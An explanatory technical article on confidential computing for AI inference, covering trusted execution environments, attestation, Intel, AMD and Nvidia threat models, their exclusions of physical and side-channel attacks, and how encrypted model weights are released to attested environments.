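# Confidential computing for AI workloads: what trusted execution environments guarantee, where they fail, and how they reduce the code that must be trusted

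## What confidential computing protects and the parts it is built from

Confidential computing is a set of hardware techniques for running a program on someone else's machine without letting the owner read or alter the program's data. The processor sets aside a protected space, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and blocks access to it from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and administrators. Intel and AMD sell server processors with this feature, Nvidia sells graphics processors (GPUs) with it, and the big cloud companies rent out machines that use it. AI has brought the technique new customers because trained models are expensive, users give them sensitive data such as medical records and source code, and both the models and the data are often processed on a third company's machines.

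### Data in use

Data can be at rest on a disk, in transit over a network, or in use by a processor. Encrypting data at rest and in transit is routine. Protecting data in use is harder because a processor cannot usefully compute on data encrypted with ordinary methods.

A language model answers a prompt by passing it through many layers of matrix multiplication, each roughly of the form y = Wx. The list of numbers x represents the prompt at that stage, W is a grid of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), and y goes on to the next step. If either W or x is scrambled, y is useless, so the server has to decrypt both before it can work on a request. Both are then readable in its memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by an AI security company and the developer of the Claude models, starts from the fact that inference needs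 full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights.

A cloud company runs many customers' virtual machines on one physical computer using a hypervisor, software that creates the virtual machines and allocates memory to each. Whoever controls the hypervisor can copy a customer's memory without a password for anything inside the virtual machine. That may be the cloud company itself, a rogue employee, or an intruder who has broken out of a neighbouring virtual machine. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes the provider's access as unrestricted and counts it among the reasons some organisations keep sensitive work out of the cloud.

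Homomorphic encryption is a mathematical alternative to TEEs. The server computes directly on encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer that only the client can decrypt. Homomorphic encryption does not yet replace TEEs for large models because it is far too slow at their size, and the usual design hides the prompt but leaves the weights readable on the server.

In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic ruled out fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which computes on data while it stays encrypted, because it was too slow. That judgement still holds, though by a smaller margin. On November 30, *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) announced that the start-up Belfort had Bel-0, an encrypted version of Llama 3.1 8B, running on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Llama 3.1 8B is a small open model with 8 billion parameters, while the largest models have hundreds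 of billions or a few trillion. According to Belfort's *Current limitations*, Bel-0 runs at 1.7 tokens (word fragments) per second, with at most 513 tokens for prompt and answer together and one user at a time. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports taking 21.6 seconds on eight workstation GPUs to process a 128-token prompt for a model of the same size. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026), a survey that predates Bel-0, estimates that encrypted inference is roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference. Speed alone would not satisfy a model owner either. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the server holds the model's weights in plaintext, and the paper states that they are not protected.

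### Three parties and their secrets

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide those involved in inference into three parties. The model owner trained or adapted the model and wants its weights and architecture hidden from everyone else. The data owner sends the prompt and wants both the prompt and the answer hidden from the model owner and the service provider. The service provider runs the hardware and wants to be unable to see the model or the data, and to convince the other two parties of this.

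Keeping the model secret and keeping the data secret are separate goals. A hospital that runs an openly published model on rented machines might need to protect only its patient records. An AI developer that installs its model in a customer's own data centre may need to protect only the weights, since the customer's prompts stay on the customer's machines. A service that must protect both is harder to build, because a single program handles every party's secrets unencrypted and must not leak any of them.

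A TEE does little for the user if the provider's web server decrypts messages before passing them into the TEE, because the provider has already seen the prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider such a design to give the data owner no confidentiality, even if it protects the model weights well.

### Isolation and memory encryption

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers, gives the standard definition in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). Confidential computing protects data while a program uses it "by performing computation in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment" (TEE). A TEE gives some level of assurance that outsiders cannot view or alter the data inside it, and cannot alter the code. The consortium counts the hypervisor, the administrators, the infrastructure's owner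 and anyone else with physical access as outsiders, though chip makers' own promises are narrower. Hiding the code is optional. A TEE does not guarantee that the service keeps running, since an operator can always shut it down.

The consortium aims only to ensure that reading the contents of a TEE is no longer an "economically or logically viable attack", and it concedes that governments and some academic laboratories may judge viability differently. ANSSI is more critical and considers the technology a useful extra layer of defence, but not secure enough to stop a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks.

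Isolation means that the processor itself blocks access to a TEE's memory. If the hypervisor or the host's operating system tries to read that memory, the hardware does not return readable contents. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the hardware also disables the tools programmers normally use to watch a running program, such as breakpoints and traces. Software could not do this alone. If an operating system module isolated a program, any other module with the same privileges could override it, so the isolation has to be enforced below all the software on the machine.

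A TEE keeps its data encrypted in the memory chips, which are usually separate from the processor on the circuit board. ANSSI describes a cycle in which the processor reads data from memory and decrypts it with a key that belongs to this one workload, the program computes on the plain values inside the processor, and the hardware encrypts the results before they return to memory. The keys stay in the hardware, where no software can read them, whatever its privileges. The multiplication y = Wx therefore still uses unencrypted numbers, and Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) likewise says that inference inside the TEE works on unencrypted data and weights. The plain values just exist in fewer places. Encryption also hides only the contents of memory, so an observer may still learn something from how long the work takes or which memory addresses the program touches. These leaks are called side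 channels.

### Measurement and attestation

A remote user cannot rely on a TEE without checking that it exists and which program it runs. The host could claim to run a TEE but run an ordinary virtual machine, or it could run a real TEE containing a program that copies every prompt to a file.

When the host loads a program into a TEE, the hardware takes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the code and settings. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the program changes, and nobody can feasibly construct a second program with the same hash. ANSSI points out that the host copies the program into memory unencrypted, so any password or decryption key inside it would be exposed. Secrets have to arrive later, after the user's checks. Model owners can deliver the keys to encrypted weights this way.

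The measurement is a hash, which is useful only to someone who knows what code it was computed from. If the model owner alone builds the program, the data owner cannot be sure what went into it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the source code open to every party, ideally with a reproducible build, so that anyone who compiles the same source gets the same file and the same hash. The measurement also covers only what the hardware loaded at the start, and a program can add memory later that the hash does not reflect. The usual remedy is a chain in which each piece of code checks the next before starting it.

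Attestation lets an outside party check the measurement. The chip holds a secret signing key, called the attestation key, which the manufacturer certifies. Suppose a clinic wants to send a patient's record to a model on a rented server. The clinic's software already holds the manufacturer's public certificate and the expected measurement, m, which the clinic obtained by compiling the published source. The exchange below follows the consortium's outline, except that the report also carries an encryption key, an addition taken from ANSSI.

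1. The clinic's software picks a random number n that it has never used before and sends it to the server.
2. The program inside the TEE creates a new pair of encryption keys. It keeps the private key and passes the public key, p, to the hardware together with n.
3. The hardware assembles a report (m′, v, n, p) and signs it with the attestation key. Here m′ is the measurement of whatever the host really loaded, and v describes the chip and its firmware version.
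4. The server sends the signed report to the clinic.
5. The clinic's software checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate, that m′ equals m, that v is not a version with known flaws, and that n is the number it has just sent.
6. If every check passes, it encrypts the record with p and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The signature prevents the host from forging the report. Comparing m′ with m detects a genuine chip running a malicious program, and checking v detects a genuine chip with old, insecure firmware. Without n, the host could record a good report and replay it later. The host carries all these messages, so without p it could forward a valid report from a real TEE and then intercept and read the record. With p in the report, only the program that holds the private key can decrypt what the clinic sends.

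All of this depends on the attestation key staying inside the chip. Anyone with a copy can sign a report for a TEE that does not exist, and the clinic's software will accept it. The consortium asks verifiers to reject signatures from compromised keys, but this helps only after someone notices the theft. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t*, a practitioner's post from 2026, also warns that a report proves the machine's state when the hardware signed it, but not its state five minutes later or who has physical access to it.

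### The trusted computing base

The clinic no longer has to trust the host, but it still has to trust every piece of hardware, firmware and software whose failure could expose or alter the protected data. Together, these are called the trusted computing base (TCB). ANSSI takes its definition of the TCB from the "Orange Book", the US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria for secure computers.

On an ordinary cloud server, the trusted computing base (TCB) is large. It includes the processor and other hardware, the firmware that starts the machine, and the host's operating system and hypervisor. It also includes the firmware, operating system, libraries and application inside the customer's virtual machine. The provider's administrators are in effect part of it too, since they can change the host's software. A serious bug in a privileged layer can compromise the security of everything that runs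 on top of it.

Confidential computing removes the host's software from the code that must be trusted, which leaves fewer places where a bug could compromise the workload. How much trusted code remains depends on where the designers draw the boundary. An enclave, as in Intel SGX, holds one program or part of one. The developer splits the application into a trusted part inside the enclave, which handles the secrets, and an untrusted part outside, which talks to the operating system and passes data in and out through narrow, checked interfaces. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) holds a whole virtual machine with its own operating system, so existing software can run in it without changes. Many writers, including ANSSI, also use "enclave" for any TEE, even though the two designs differ by millions of lines of trusted code.

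The layers that a user has to trust in each arrangement, after ANSSI, are these:

| Layer | Ordinary virtual machine | Confidential virtual machine | Enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor and its firmware | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Host's boot firmware | Yes | No | No |
| Hypervisor and host operating system | Yes | No | No |
| Virtual machine's firmware | Yes | Yes, often the cloud provider's own | No |
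| Guest operating system | Yes | Yes | No |
| Application | Yes | Yes | Only the part inside |

Real deployments are less clear-cut than the table suggests. In CVMs, the cloud provider often supplies both the firmware that starts the virtual machine and a software component that attests to the later stages of start-up, and ANSSI found that customers typically cannot control either. With enclaves, splitting an application is laborious, so developers turned to frameworks that put the whole application and a compatibility layer inside the enclave, which loses much of the reduction in trusted code that a smaller enclave would provide.

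Customers must trust the chip maker whichever design they pick. The clinic can do without trusting the cloud company only as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude.

### From SGX to confidential GPUs

TEEs began in mobile phones, and a telecoms industry group first formalised them in 2006. ANSSI excludes some TEEs, such as Arm's TrustZone, from confidential computing because they lack a remote check on running code. Intel's SGX (Software Guard Extensions) has this check. It reached the market about a decade ago and made the enclave the first commercially popular form of the technology.

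SGX was poorly suited to AI. ANSSI notes that it performed poorly on memory-intensive work, restricted how programmers could write their code, and did not support GPUs. The first version also fixed a program's memory layout at the start. SGX 2.0 removed that restriction but, according to ANSSI, gave up memory integrity, the protection against tampering with stored data, in exchange for speed and flexibility. That protection matters when an attacker can physically access the memory hardware.

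AMD instead chose to protect a whole virtual machine with SEV (Secure Encrypted Virtualization), whose current version is SEV-SNP. Intel followed with TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and Arm with its Confidential Compute Architecture. In late 2025 ANSSI still considered the tools for enclaves more mature, but expected most new development to go into confidential virtual machines (CVMs). Amazon's Nitro Enclaves run on Amazon's custom hardware, so the cloud provider is also the manufacturer.

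None of these designs alone covered the GPU, which performs most AI computation. The GPU is a separate device with its own memory, so the weights and prompts have to be sent to it. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, describes Nvidia's H100 as the first GPU to support confidential computing. The main processor still needs a TEE because it runs the program that receives the prompt and launches the GPU's calculations, and that program handles unencrypted text and weights. Usually, a CVM decrypts the data, encrypts it again for the GPU and sends it to the GPU, which decrypts it and computes.

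Accounts differ on whether data is encrypted in the accelerator's memory. Hazy Research says that all code and data on the H100 are encrypted, including in memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic, writing about accelerators in general, describe the data as unencrypted in the chip's private memory and protected by isolation. The difference matters to anyone worried about attackers with physical access to the hardware, and Nvidia's specification is the best source for resolving it.

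Pattern Labs and Anthropic also sketch a simpler design that would need one TEE instead of two. Only the accelerator can obtain the decryption keys, and the main processor forwards data it cannot read. For accelerators with no protection of their own, the TEE on the main processor can claim exclusive use of the device, but data travels to the device unencrypted. Intel's *Confidential Computing* presents the newer TDX Connect as a secure channel to accelerators from any vendor that attach over PCIe, the standard connector inside servers. Large models often run on many accelerators at once, so their data also crosses the high-speed links between those chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not analyze the security of those links.

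## What the manufacturers' specifications promise and exclude

Chip makers publish documents that set out which attackers each product should stop. A valid attestation report shows the clinic in the earlier example that its patient record is going to a genuine TDX or SEV-SNP machine, but the value of that depends on what Intel or AMD promised such a machine would do. Broadly, they promise a lot of protection against hostile software on the host, but much less against someone with a probe on the memory bus, the wires between the processor and its memory modules.

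### Four guarantees and two kinds of attacker

Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the protected data. Integrity means that they cannot change it without the program detecting the change. Freshness means that a program reading its memory gets the latest value it wrote, and availability means that the program can run.

Freshness, the least familiar of these guarantees, means that a program reads the latest value written, not an older one. Suppose the clinic's program stores a 1 at some address when a patient consents to the use of a record, and overwrites it with a 0 when the patient withdraws consent. Without freshness, an attacker who saved the encrypted 1 can put it back later without decrypting it. The program then decrypts a valid value and keeps using the record. Manufacturers often count freshness as part of integrity. AMD (2020) promises in its white paper on SEV-SNP that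 a virtual machine able to read a private page "must always read the value it last wrote", which covers both guarantees.

The strength of each guarantee depends on the attacker. Host software can reach memory only through the processor, which can block the access. A person who fits an interposer, a small circuit between the processor and a memory module, can act on the traffic without passing the processor's access checks. In each cell below, the first word is the promise against hostile host software and the second is the promise against physical attack.

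| Product | Confidentiality | Integrity | Freshness | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SGX | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | No |
| Server SGX and TDX, logical integrity mode | Yes / Partial | Yes / No | Yes / No | No |
| Server SGX and TDX, cryptographic integrity mode | Yes / Partial | Yes / Partial | Yes / No | No |
| SEV-SNP | Yes / Partial | Yes / No | Yes / No | No |
| Nvidia GPU, data crossing PCIe | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | No |

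The Intel rows are based on comparisons that Intel published in Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, and in a technical paper on memory protection by Intel (2026). The AMD and Nvidia rows are based on an interpretation of those companies' written descriptions. For Intel, "partial" confidentiality means that the encryption holds against an attacker who sees the encrypted memory only once. For AMD, it means that the company promises protection if someone removes the memory chips and analyses them elsewhere.

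### Who is shut out, and who holds the keys

All the SGX enclaves on a machine share one memory encryption key, according to Johnson and colleagues, and the processor uses access checks to keep them apart from each other and from the operating system. Those checks matter because data is unencrypted in the processor's caches.

Intel calls a TDX virtual machine a trust domain. In a security review of TDX 1.5, Google lists the parties that the design treats as hostile: the hypervisor, the host's operating system and boot firmware, ordinary virtual machines and other trust domains. The TDX module, which is Intel software running in a special processor mode, takes over the hypervisor's security-critical jobs. Each memory address carries a number that selects an encryption key. Outside the special mode, the processor rejects any address that carries a trust domain's key number, so the hypervisor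 cannot use that key to decrypt the domain's memory.

In SEV-SNP, AMD trusts its own chip, the chip's built-in security processor, and the virtual machine itself. It assumes that all other software and every plugged-in device is malicious and may be conspiring. AMD designed the two earlier versions, SEV and SEV-ES, for a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, one that might contain bugs but was not itself the attacker. SEV-SNP adds a table with an entry for every 4-kilobyte page of memory that virtual machines may use. The entry records who owns the page and where in the owner's memory it belongs. The processor checks the table on every write and allows only the owner to write. The virtual machine must also approve each new page before using it, which prevents the hypervisor from quietly swapping one page for another. Attackers have since targeted the table itself.

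In AMD's 2020 design, a hypervisor that reads a protected page gets only encrypted bytes. TDX hides even the encrypted bytes, because the hardware keeps an ownership mark for every 64-byte line of memory and returns a fixed pattern when an outsider reads a protected line.

Unlike the memory keys, which stay inside the chip, the root keys used for attestation are sometimes also stored elsewhere. Each SGX processor contains a root key for proving its identity. Johnson and colleagues state that Intel stores a copy and uses it to derive and certify the processor's signing keys. Servers with several processors generate a new shared root key in the field and send a copy to a registration service. These copies are one reason a customer has to trust the chip maker.

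Amazon's Nitro Enclaves include the hypervisor, which Amazon writes and operates, in the trusted computing base. The hypervisor splits off part of a customer's virtual machine as an enclave with its own processor cores and memory. The enclave has no disk or network connection, only a local channel to the machine it came from. This isolation keeps out the customer's own administrators and anyone who breaks into the parent machine, but a customer who distrusts Amazon gets much less from the design. Nitro is not in the table because the table assumes a hostile hypervisor.

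### Why encrypted memory can be out of date

Intel's server chips encrypt memory with a method called AES-XTS. For a key K, an address a and a 16-byte block of data p, the chip stores

c = E(K, a, p).

Nothing in the formula changes with time, so if the program writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted bytes are the same both times.

Someone watching the memory bus can exploit this by building a dictionary for each address, recording which encrypted block appears when the program is known to be handling a certain value. Intel accepts that AES-XTS does not prevent this and suggests that programmers work around it by mixing random data into sensitive values. The random data must change on every write, because adding it once only makes the dictionary bigger.

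The fixed formula also explains the lack of freshness protection. An old ciphertext c put back at its old address decrypts correctly because the chip has no record of a newer one. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) compare such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

The original SGX could detect when an attacker replaced data in protected memory with an older copy. It kept a counter for each piece of protected memory, raised it on every write, and stored a tag computed from the data and the counter together. An old value then failed the check against the new counter. To stop an attacker from rewinding the counters too, SGX protected them with another layer of counters, and so on up a tree whose top stayed inside the processor, where an interposer cannot reach.

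The tree did not scale well. In Intel's design each added level multiplies the amount of protected memory by 8, so going from 128 megabytes to 128 gigabytes takes four more levels. The processor may have to fetch several of the tree's counters from memory to complete one read, and the tree itself takes up memory. Johnson and colleagues describe how both problems became hard to tolerate once customers began to put whole applications into enclaves, and Intel dropped the tree from server SGX. ANSSI links the removal to SGX 2.0, but Intel links it to the move to large servers.

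Intel still promises freshness against software attacks on server SGX. Host software that cannot write to an enclave's memory cannot put old values there. It could get around this restriction through aliasing, where two addresses lead to the same physical memory cell and the host writes through the unprotected one. The tree used to detect this. Server SGX instead uses a mark, stored in spare bits of the memory module, that shows whether the last write came from protected code. If an enclave reads a line without the mark, the system treats this as an attack and disables SGX. The mark cannot reveal when two protected addresses overlap, so trusted firmware checks for this when the machine starts. These protections depend on the memory modules behaving as the processor expects, and a physical attacker can change how they behave.

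### TDX's two integrity modes

In logical integrity mode, TDX relies on the ownership mark. The host can still overwrite a line of a trust domain's memory, but doing so clears the mark. When the domain next reads that line, it gets a fixed pattern and an error signal, so the host can destroy data but cannot substitute its own.

Cryptographic integrity mode adds a tag to every line:

t = MAC(k, c, T(a), o).

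A message authentication code (MAC) is a short checksum that only someone with the secret key k can compute. Its inputs are the encrypted data c, a scrambled form T(a) of the address that also depends on the domain's encryption key, and the ownership mark o. The processor recomputes the MAC on each read to detect encrypted data that someone has altered, moved from another address or copied from another trust domain. The MAC is 28 or 29 bits long (Intel gives both figures), so a random forgery would pass roughly once in 268 million attempts at 28 bits. The mode also gives better protection against Rowhammer, a software attack that flips bits in memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring cells.

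The inputs still don't include a counter, so an attacker who saves c and t together and restores both at the same address will pass the check. Intel's own comparison lists no protection against physical replay in either mode. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, a physical attacker can corrupt other customers' trust domains in logical mode. They say cryptographic mode prevents tampering across domains with different keys, but attackers can still tamper with a domain of their own, including the measurement it reports to the outside world.

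Cryptographic mode reduces reliability because its tags occupy space that the memory modules would otherwise use for error correction. Not all processors support it; Intel (2025) lists it for fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 models with performance cores.

### How the exclusions are worded

When researchers attacked SGX with interposers in 2025, Intel pointed to the 2021 paper and replied that its memory encryption does not cover such attacks. It declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw. The paper does support Intel on integrity and replay, where the table has a plain "No" for hardware attacks. On confidentiality, the table has a "Yes" with an asterisk, and the limitation is in the note underneath, where a customer could easily have missed it.

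AMD's position has a similar gap. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD declares physical attacks out of scope for SEV-SNP, plans no mitigation, and cites its 2020 white paper. But in the white paper, AMD promises to block some physical attacks and excludes those that alter memory on a running machine. The paper's threat table has one entry for offline examination of memory chips and another for active corruption. Neither entry covers passively reading the bus while the machine runs, which is how the 2025 attack exposed encrypted data.

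Nvidia's documents conflict with those of its partners on physical attacks. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists as a main goal that interposers on PCIe and the main memory bus cannot leak data or code. Nvidia can deliver this for PCIe, where its own hardware does half of the encryption, but for main memory it relies on Intel or AMD, and both disclaim this protection. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, however, excludes physical attack from what a CVM protects against. Whether manufacturers should exclude these attacks is disputed. A buyer is better off planning around the processor maker's narrower promise, since every prompt passes through the processor's memory on its way to the GPU.

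### A tensor's journey to the GPU

A tensor is a block of numbers, such as a layer's weights W or the list x that represents a prompt. It starts in the CVM's private memory, which the GPU cannot read. The GPU is also untrusted until it has been verified.

Nvidia's driver, inside the CVM, and the firmware on the GPU first set up a secure session. They agree on a shared secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a standard way for two parties to derive a key over a line that others can read, and derive the session keys from that secret. The GPU then produces its own attestation report. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each chip at manufacture, and the GPU signs the report with a key derived from the chip's identity. A verifier compares the measurements in the report with the reference values that Nvidia publishes for each firmware and driver version. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security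 That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a joint check, in which the company's attestation service verifies the GPU's report together with the CPU's before anyone releases a decryption key.

The CVM can now send the tensor to the GPU, following the sequence described in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023). The CVM encrypts the tensor and places it in a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that the host can also read. The GPU copies the encrypted tensor into its own memory, decrypts it and does the computation. It then encrypts the result, puts it back in the buffer and signals the CVM that the result is ready.

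This transfer uses AES-GCM, which provides the freshness that main memory lacks. Each message is encrypted with the session key and a number that increases by one each time, and it carries a tag that exposes tampering. The receiver keeps its own count rather than accepting the sender's number. If the host records message 7 and replays it when the GPU's count has reached 8, the check fails. Because messages arrive in order, each end needs only one counter. Memory would need a separate counter for every location, since a program can read its memory in any order.

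The tensor is in plaintext once it reaches the GPU, so Hazy Research's description of the H100's memory as encrypted, which the previous section left in dispute, is wrong. Nvidia may have encouraged the mistake, since Nertney and Mandakolathur refer in passing to keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories". But *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the H100 by IBM and Ohio State researchers, states that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory at runtime. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) likewise describes a firewall around a protected region of that memory, with no encryption inside it. The memory chips sit in the same package as the GPU, so there is no exposed slot for an interposer. An attacker would have to open the package, which would probably destroy it. Nvidia does not promise protection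 against such sophisticated physical attacks.

Confidential mode also restricts the tools engineers normally use to inspect the GPU. It disables JTAG, the standard hardware debugging port, and limits the server's remote management controller to basic health information. It also disables the performance counters, because an observer could infer from them what the GPU is doing. Developers need those counters to speed up their code, so Nvidia provides a development mode that keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on. The attestation report shows which mode is active, and a verifier should reject development mode for real data.

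Some information remains visible to the host. Gu and colleagues found in tests that commands from the driver to the GPU are encrypted in transit, but the bookkeeping data of the queue that carries them is not. In their slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, they conclude that Nvidia's design "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". Because most of the components are closed, they had to reconstruct much of the design by intercepting traffic and reading patents. They could not establish which of the GPU's security processors signs the attestation report, because Nvidia's patents and a talk about the design name different ones. Both processors are inside the trusted boundary, so the promise to customers is the same either way, but outsiders have few ways to check it.

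Buyers should also check the CPU paired with the GPU. Nertney's 2023 paper required SEV-SNP on AMD machines. The 2025 version requires only SEV and recommends SEV-SNP, although AMD designed plain SEV for a benign hypervisor.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

A large model's data must also be protected as it moves between GPUs. Nvidia connects its GPUs with a fast link called NVLink, and it has changed how it handles security on that link with each generation.

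| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one protected group | 1, or all 8 in a server | Up to 8 | 72 |
| CPU to GPU | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Bounce buffers, or direct encrypted access with a compatible CPU | Encrypted |
| GPU to GPU | Not encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |

Hopper's multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches between them to one CVM. Traffic to and from the CPU is encrypted, but Nertney and Mandakolathur state that traffic over NVLink is not. Nvidia reasons that no other customer has access to those links. This protects the data from other customers but not from anyone who can physically tap the links. Nvidia also extended attestation to the switches, so a verifier can check their configuration.

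Blackwell encrypts NVLink. It can also do without the bounce buffer by using two industry standards. TDISP lets a CVM accept a device into its trusted environment, and IDE encrypts the PCIe connection in hardware. The GPU can then read the CVM's private memory directly. The CPU and GPU must both support this, as must any PCIe switch between them. Intel's CPU-side support for this is called TDX Connect, and Intel calls bounce buffers a stepping stone towards it.

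Blackwell also lets several customers share one set of switches, in groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Yin and Wang, who work for the confidential cloud provider Phala, ran separate protected groups side by side on a B300 server. They found that attestation does not let a customer verify the switches' routes or the program on the host that sets them. The customer therefore has to rely on the link encryption, which should make a misrouted message unreadable at the wrong GPU if it works as described.

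Vera Rubin extends the protected group to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every bus across 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the NVLink network. An Nvidia representative quoted in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* called it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. The system is now in production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*, and Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave are among the clouds adopting Nvidia's confidential computing. Nvidia also makes the Vera CPU, so customers of this rack no longer have to trust Intel or AMD, but they have to trust Nvidia more. These launch descriptions contain far less engineering detail than the Hopper and Blackwell papers. Encrypting every link does not by itself encrypt the GPU's own memory or mean that customers can now verify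 the switches' routing.

### What a working TEE does not stop

Even if every promise above holds and nobody attacks the hardware, the clinic's record can still leak, because a TEE runs whatever program it contains. If a developer left a debugging option on, the program may write each prompt to an ordinary log file. The measurement will still match, and the attestation will pass. NVIDIA lists this kind of logging, vulnerable inference code, and a malicious system image from the model provider among the things its design does not prevent. Memory encryption also does not stop an attacker from sending a prompt crafted to exploit a bug in the inference program.

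Weights and training data can also leak through the model's answers, which the TEE has to let out. For a single layer, y = Wx, a user who could choose x freely and see y exactly could send (1, 0, 0, …) to get the first column of W, then repeat this for each position to recover the whole matrix. A real service takes in text, passes it through many nonlinear layers and returns text, which makes copying the weights far harder, but each answer still carries some information about them. In an attack called model inversion, the attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct sensitive parts of its training data. Intel presents confidential computing as a defence, but ordinary software has to carry out the measures it lists, which are limiting the type and number of queries and adding noise to the responses. The TEE provides assurance that this software is running and that the operator has not switched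 it off.

Even when the encryption is sound, the size and timing of network traffic reveal information about its content. Many chat services send an answer word by word as the model produces it, and encryption usually leaves the length of each message unchanged apart from a fixed overhead. If the clinic's service sends each word, with the space before it, as one message, "The biopsy was malignant" has lengths of 3, 7, 4 and 10 characters, and "The biopsy was benign" has 3, 7, 4 and 7. An observer who knows the usual form of these reports can read the diagnosis from the size of the fourth message. The delay before an answer and its total length also reveal something about the request. A service can pad every message to the same size, which uses more bandwidth, or send words in batches, which adds delay, but its developers have to build that in.

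AMD does not protect against fingerprinting, where the hypervisor identifies the program a virtual machine is running from its memory accesses and performance data. AMD argues that the data is usually more sensitive than the identity of the software. Intel warns that a safeguard it added to TDX's caches can let an attacker track memory accesses more precisely, down to a single 64-byte line. Both companies leave it to programmers to write sensitive code so that its access patterns do not depend on secrets.

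The manufacturers deliberately exclude denial of service from all of these threat models. A cloud company has to be able to reclaim its machines, so AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can always regain control from a virtual machine or terminate it without the guest's consent. Intel likewise says it excludes such attacks on TDX because the hypervisor controls the virtual machine's resources, so a clinic that cannot tolerate an outage needs a second provider.

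## How model weights are released into a protected environment

A model owner has to send the weights to a machine that someone else controls, while ensuring that only a program the owner has approved can read them. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the weights stay encrypted everywhere outside the TEE, and a key service releases the decryption key only after checking an attestation report. Anyone who can bypass this step, called key release, can read the weights, however well the processor isolates the TEE.

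Nvidia publishes a similar architecture for installing proprietary models on customers' own machines. It is meant for companies that do not want to send their data to an outside service, and for AI developers who do not want to give those companies readable weights.

### From encrypted file to answer

The owner first encrypts the weights in two layers, a common method called envelope encryption. A random data key k encrypts the weights W, and a wrapping key K, which stays in the key service, encrypts k:

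C = E(k, W)

w = E(K, k)

C is the encrypted model, which can be very large, while w is only a few dozen bytes. Both can be kept in ordinary cloud storage because neither is readable without K. The key service needs to process only w, so the weights never pass through it. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) proposes packing the encrypted weights into a container image, the usual format for distributing cloud software, so that existing tools can deliver them.

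Large models can also exceed the limits on how much data a cipher can safely encrypt. AES-GCM can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in one message. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so its owner has to encrypt it in at least 30 pieces. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against using one key for too many models or copies. Envelope encryption makes it easy to give each model its own key, k.

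The release then goes as follows:

1. Software on the host starts a program called the loader inside the TEE, and the hardware measures it. The loader can decrypt and run models, but contains no weights or keys.
2. The loader fetches C and w from storage. It also creates a temporary pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside the TEE.
3. The loader opens an encrypted connection to the key service and sends w with an attestation report that contains the temporary public key, p. The host carries this traffic but cannot read it.
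4. The key service checks the report's signature and compares the measurement with the one the owner approved. If both are right, it uses K to recover k and sends back E(p, k).
5. The loader recovers k with its private key, then uses k to decrypt the weights.
6. A user's software checks the TEE, as the clinic's did, and sends an encrypted prompt. The loader decrypts it, runs the model, and encrypts the answer before it leaves the TEE.

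Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a working system in which the model owner and the user each make their own check. The secret in their system is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a public model for some task. Each adapted layer computes

y = W₀x + λBAx,

where W₀ is public, A and B are the owner's two secret matrices, and λ sets how strongly they count. The adapter's owner and the client connect to the TEE separately and verify its report, after which the owner releases the adapter's key and the client releases the prompt.

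During the experiments, an automatic update to the guest operating system changed three entries in the boot log, so the verifier did not release the key, even though the processor's firmware was up to date. This was the correct response to unapproved software, but it means a routine update can take a service down until the owner approves the new measurements.

Li and colleagues also dealt with a weakness in step 5. If a loader checks a file's hash and then reopens the file to use it, the host, which controls the storage, could swap the file in between. Their loader reads the file into the TEE's memory, checks it there and passes those same bytes to the inference software.

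Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a version of the joint CPU and GPU check in which the key service can send the evidence to verification services run by Nvidia or Intel. This saves the model owner from writing difficult checking code, but if a verification service wrongly approves a report, the key service can release the key to an attacker.

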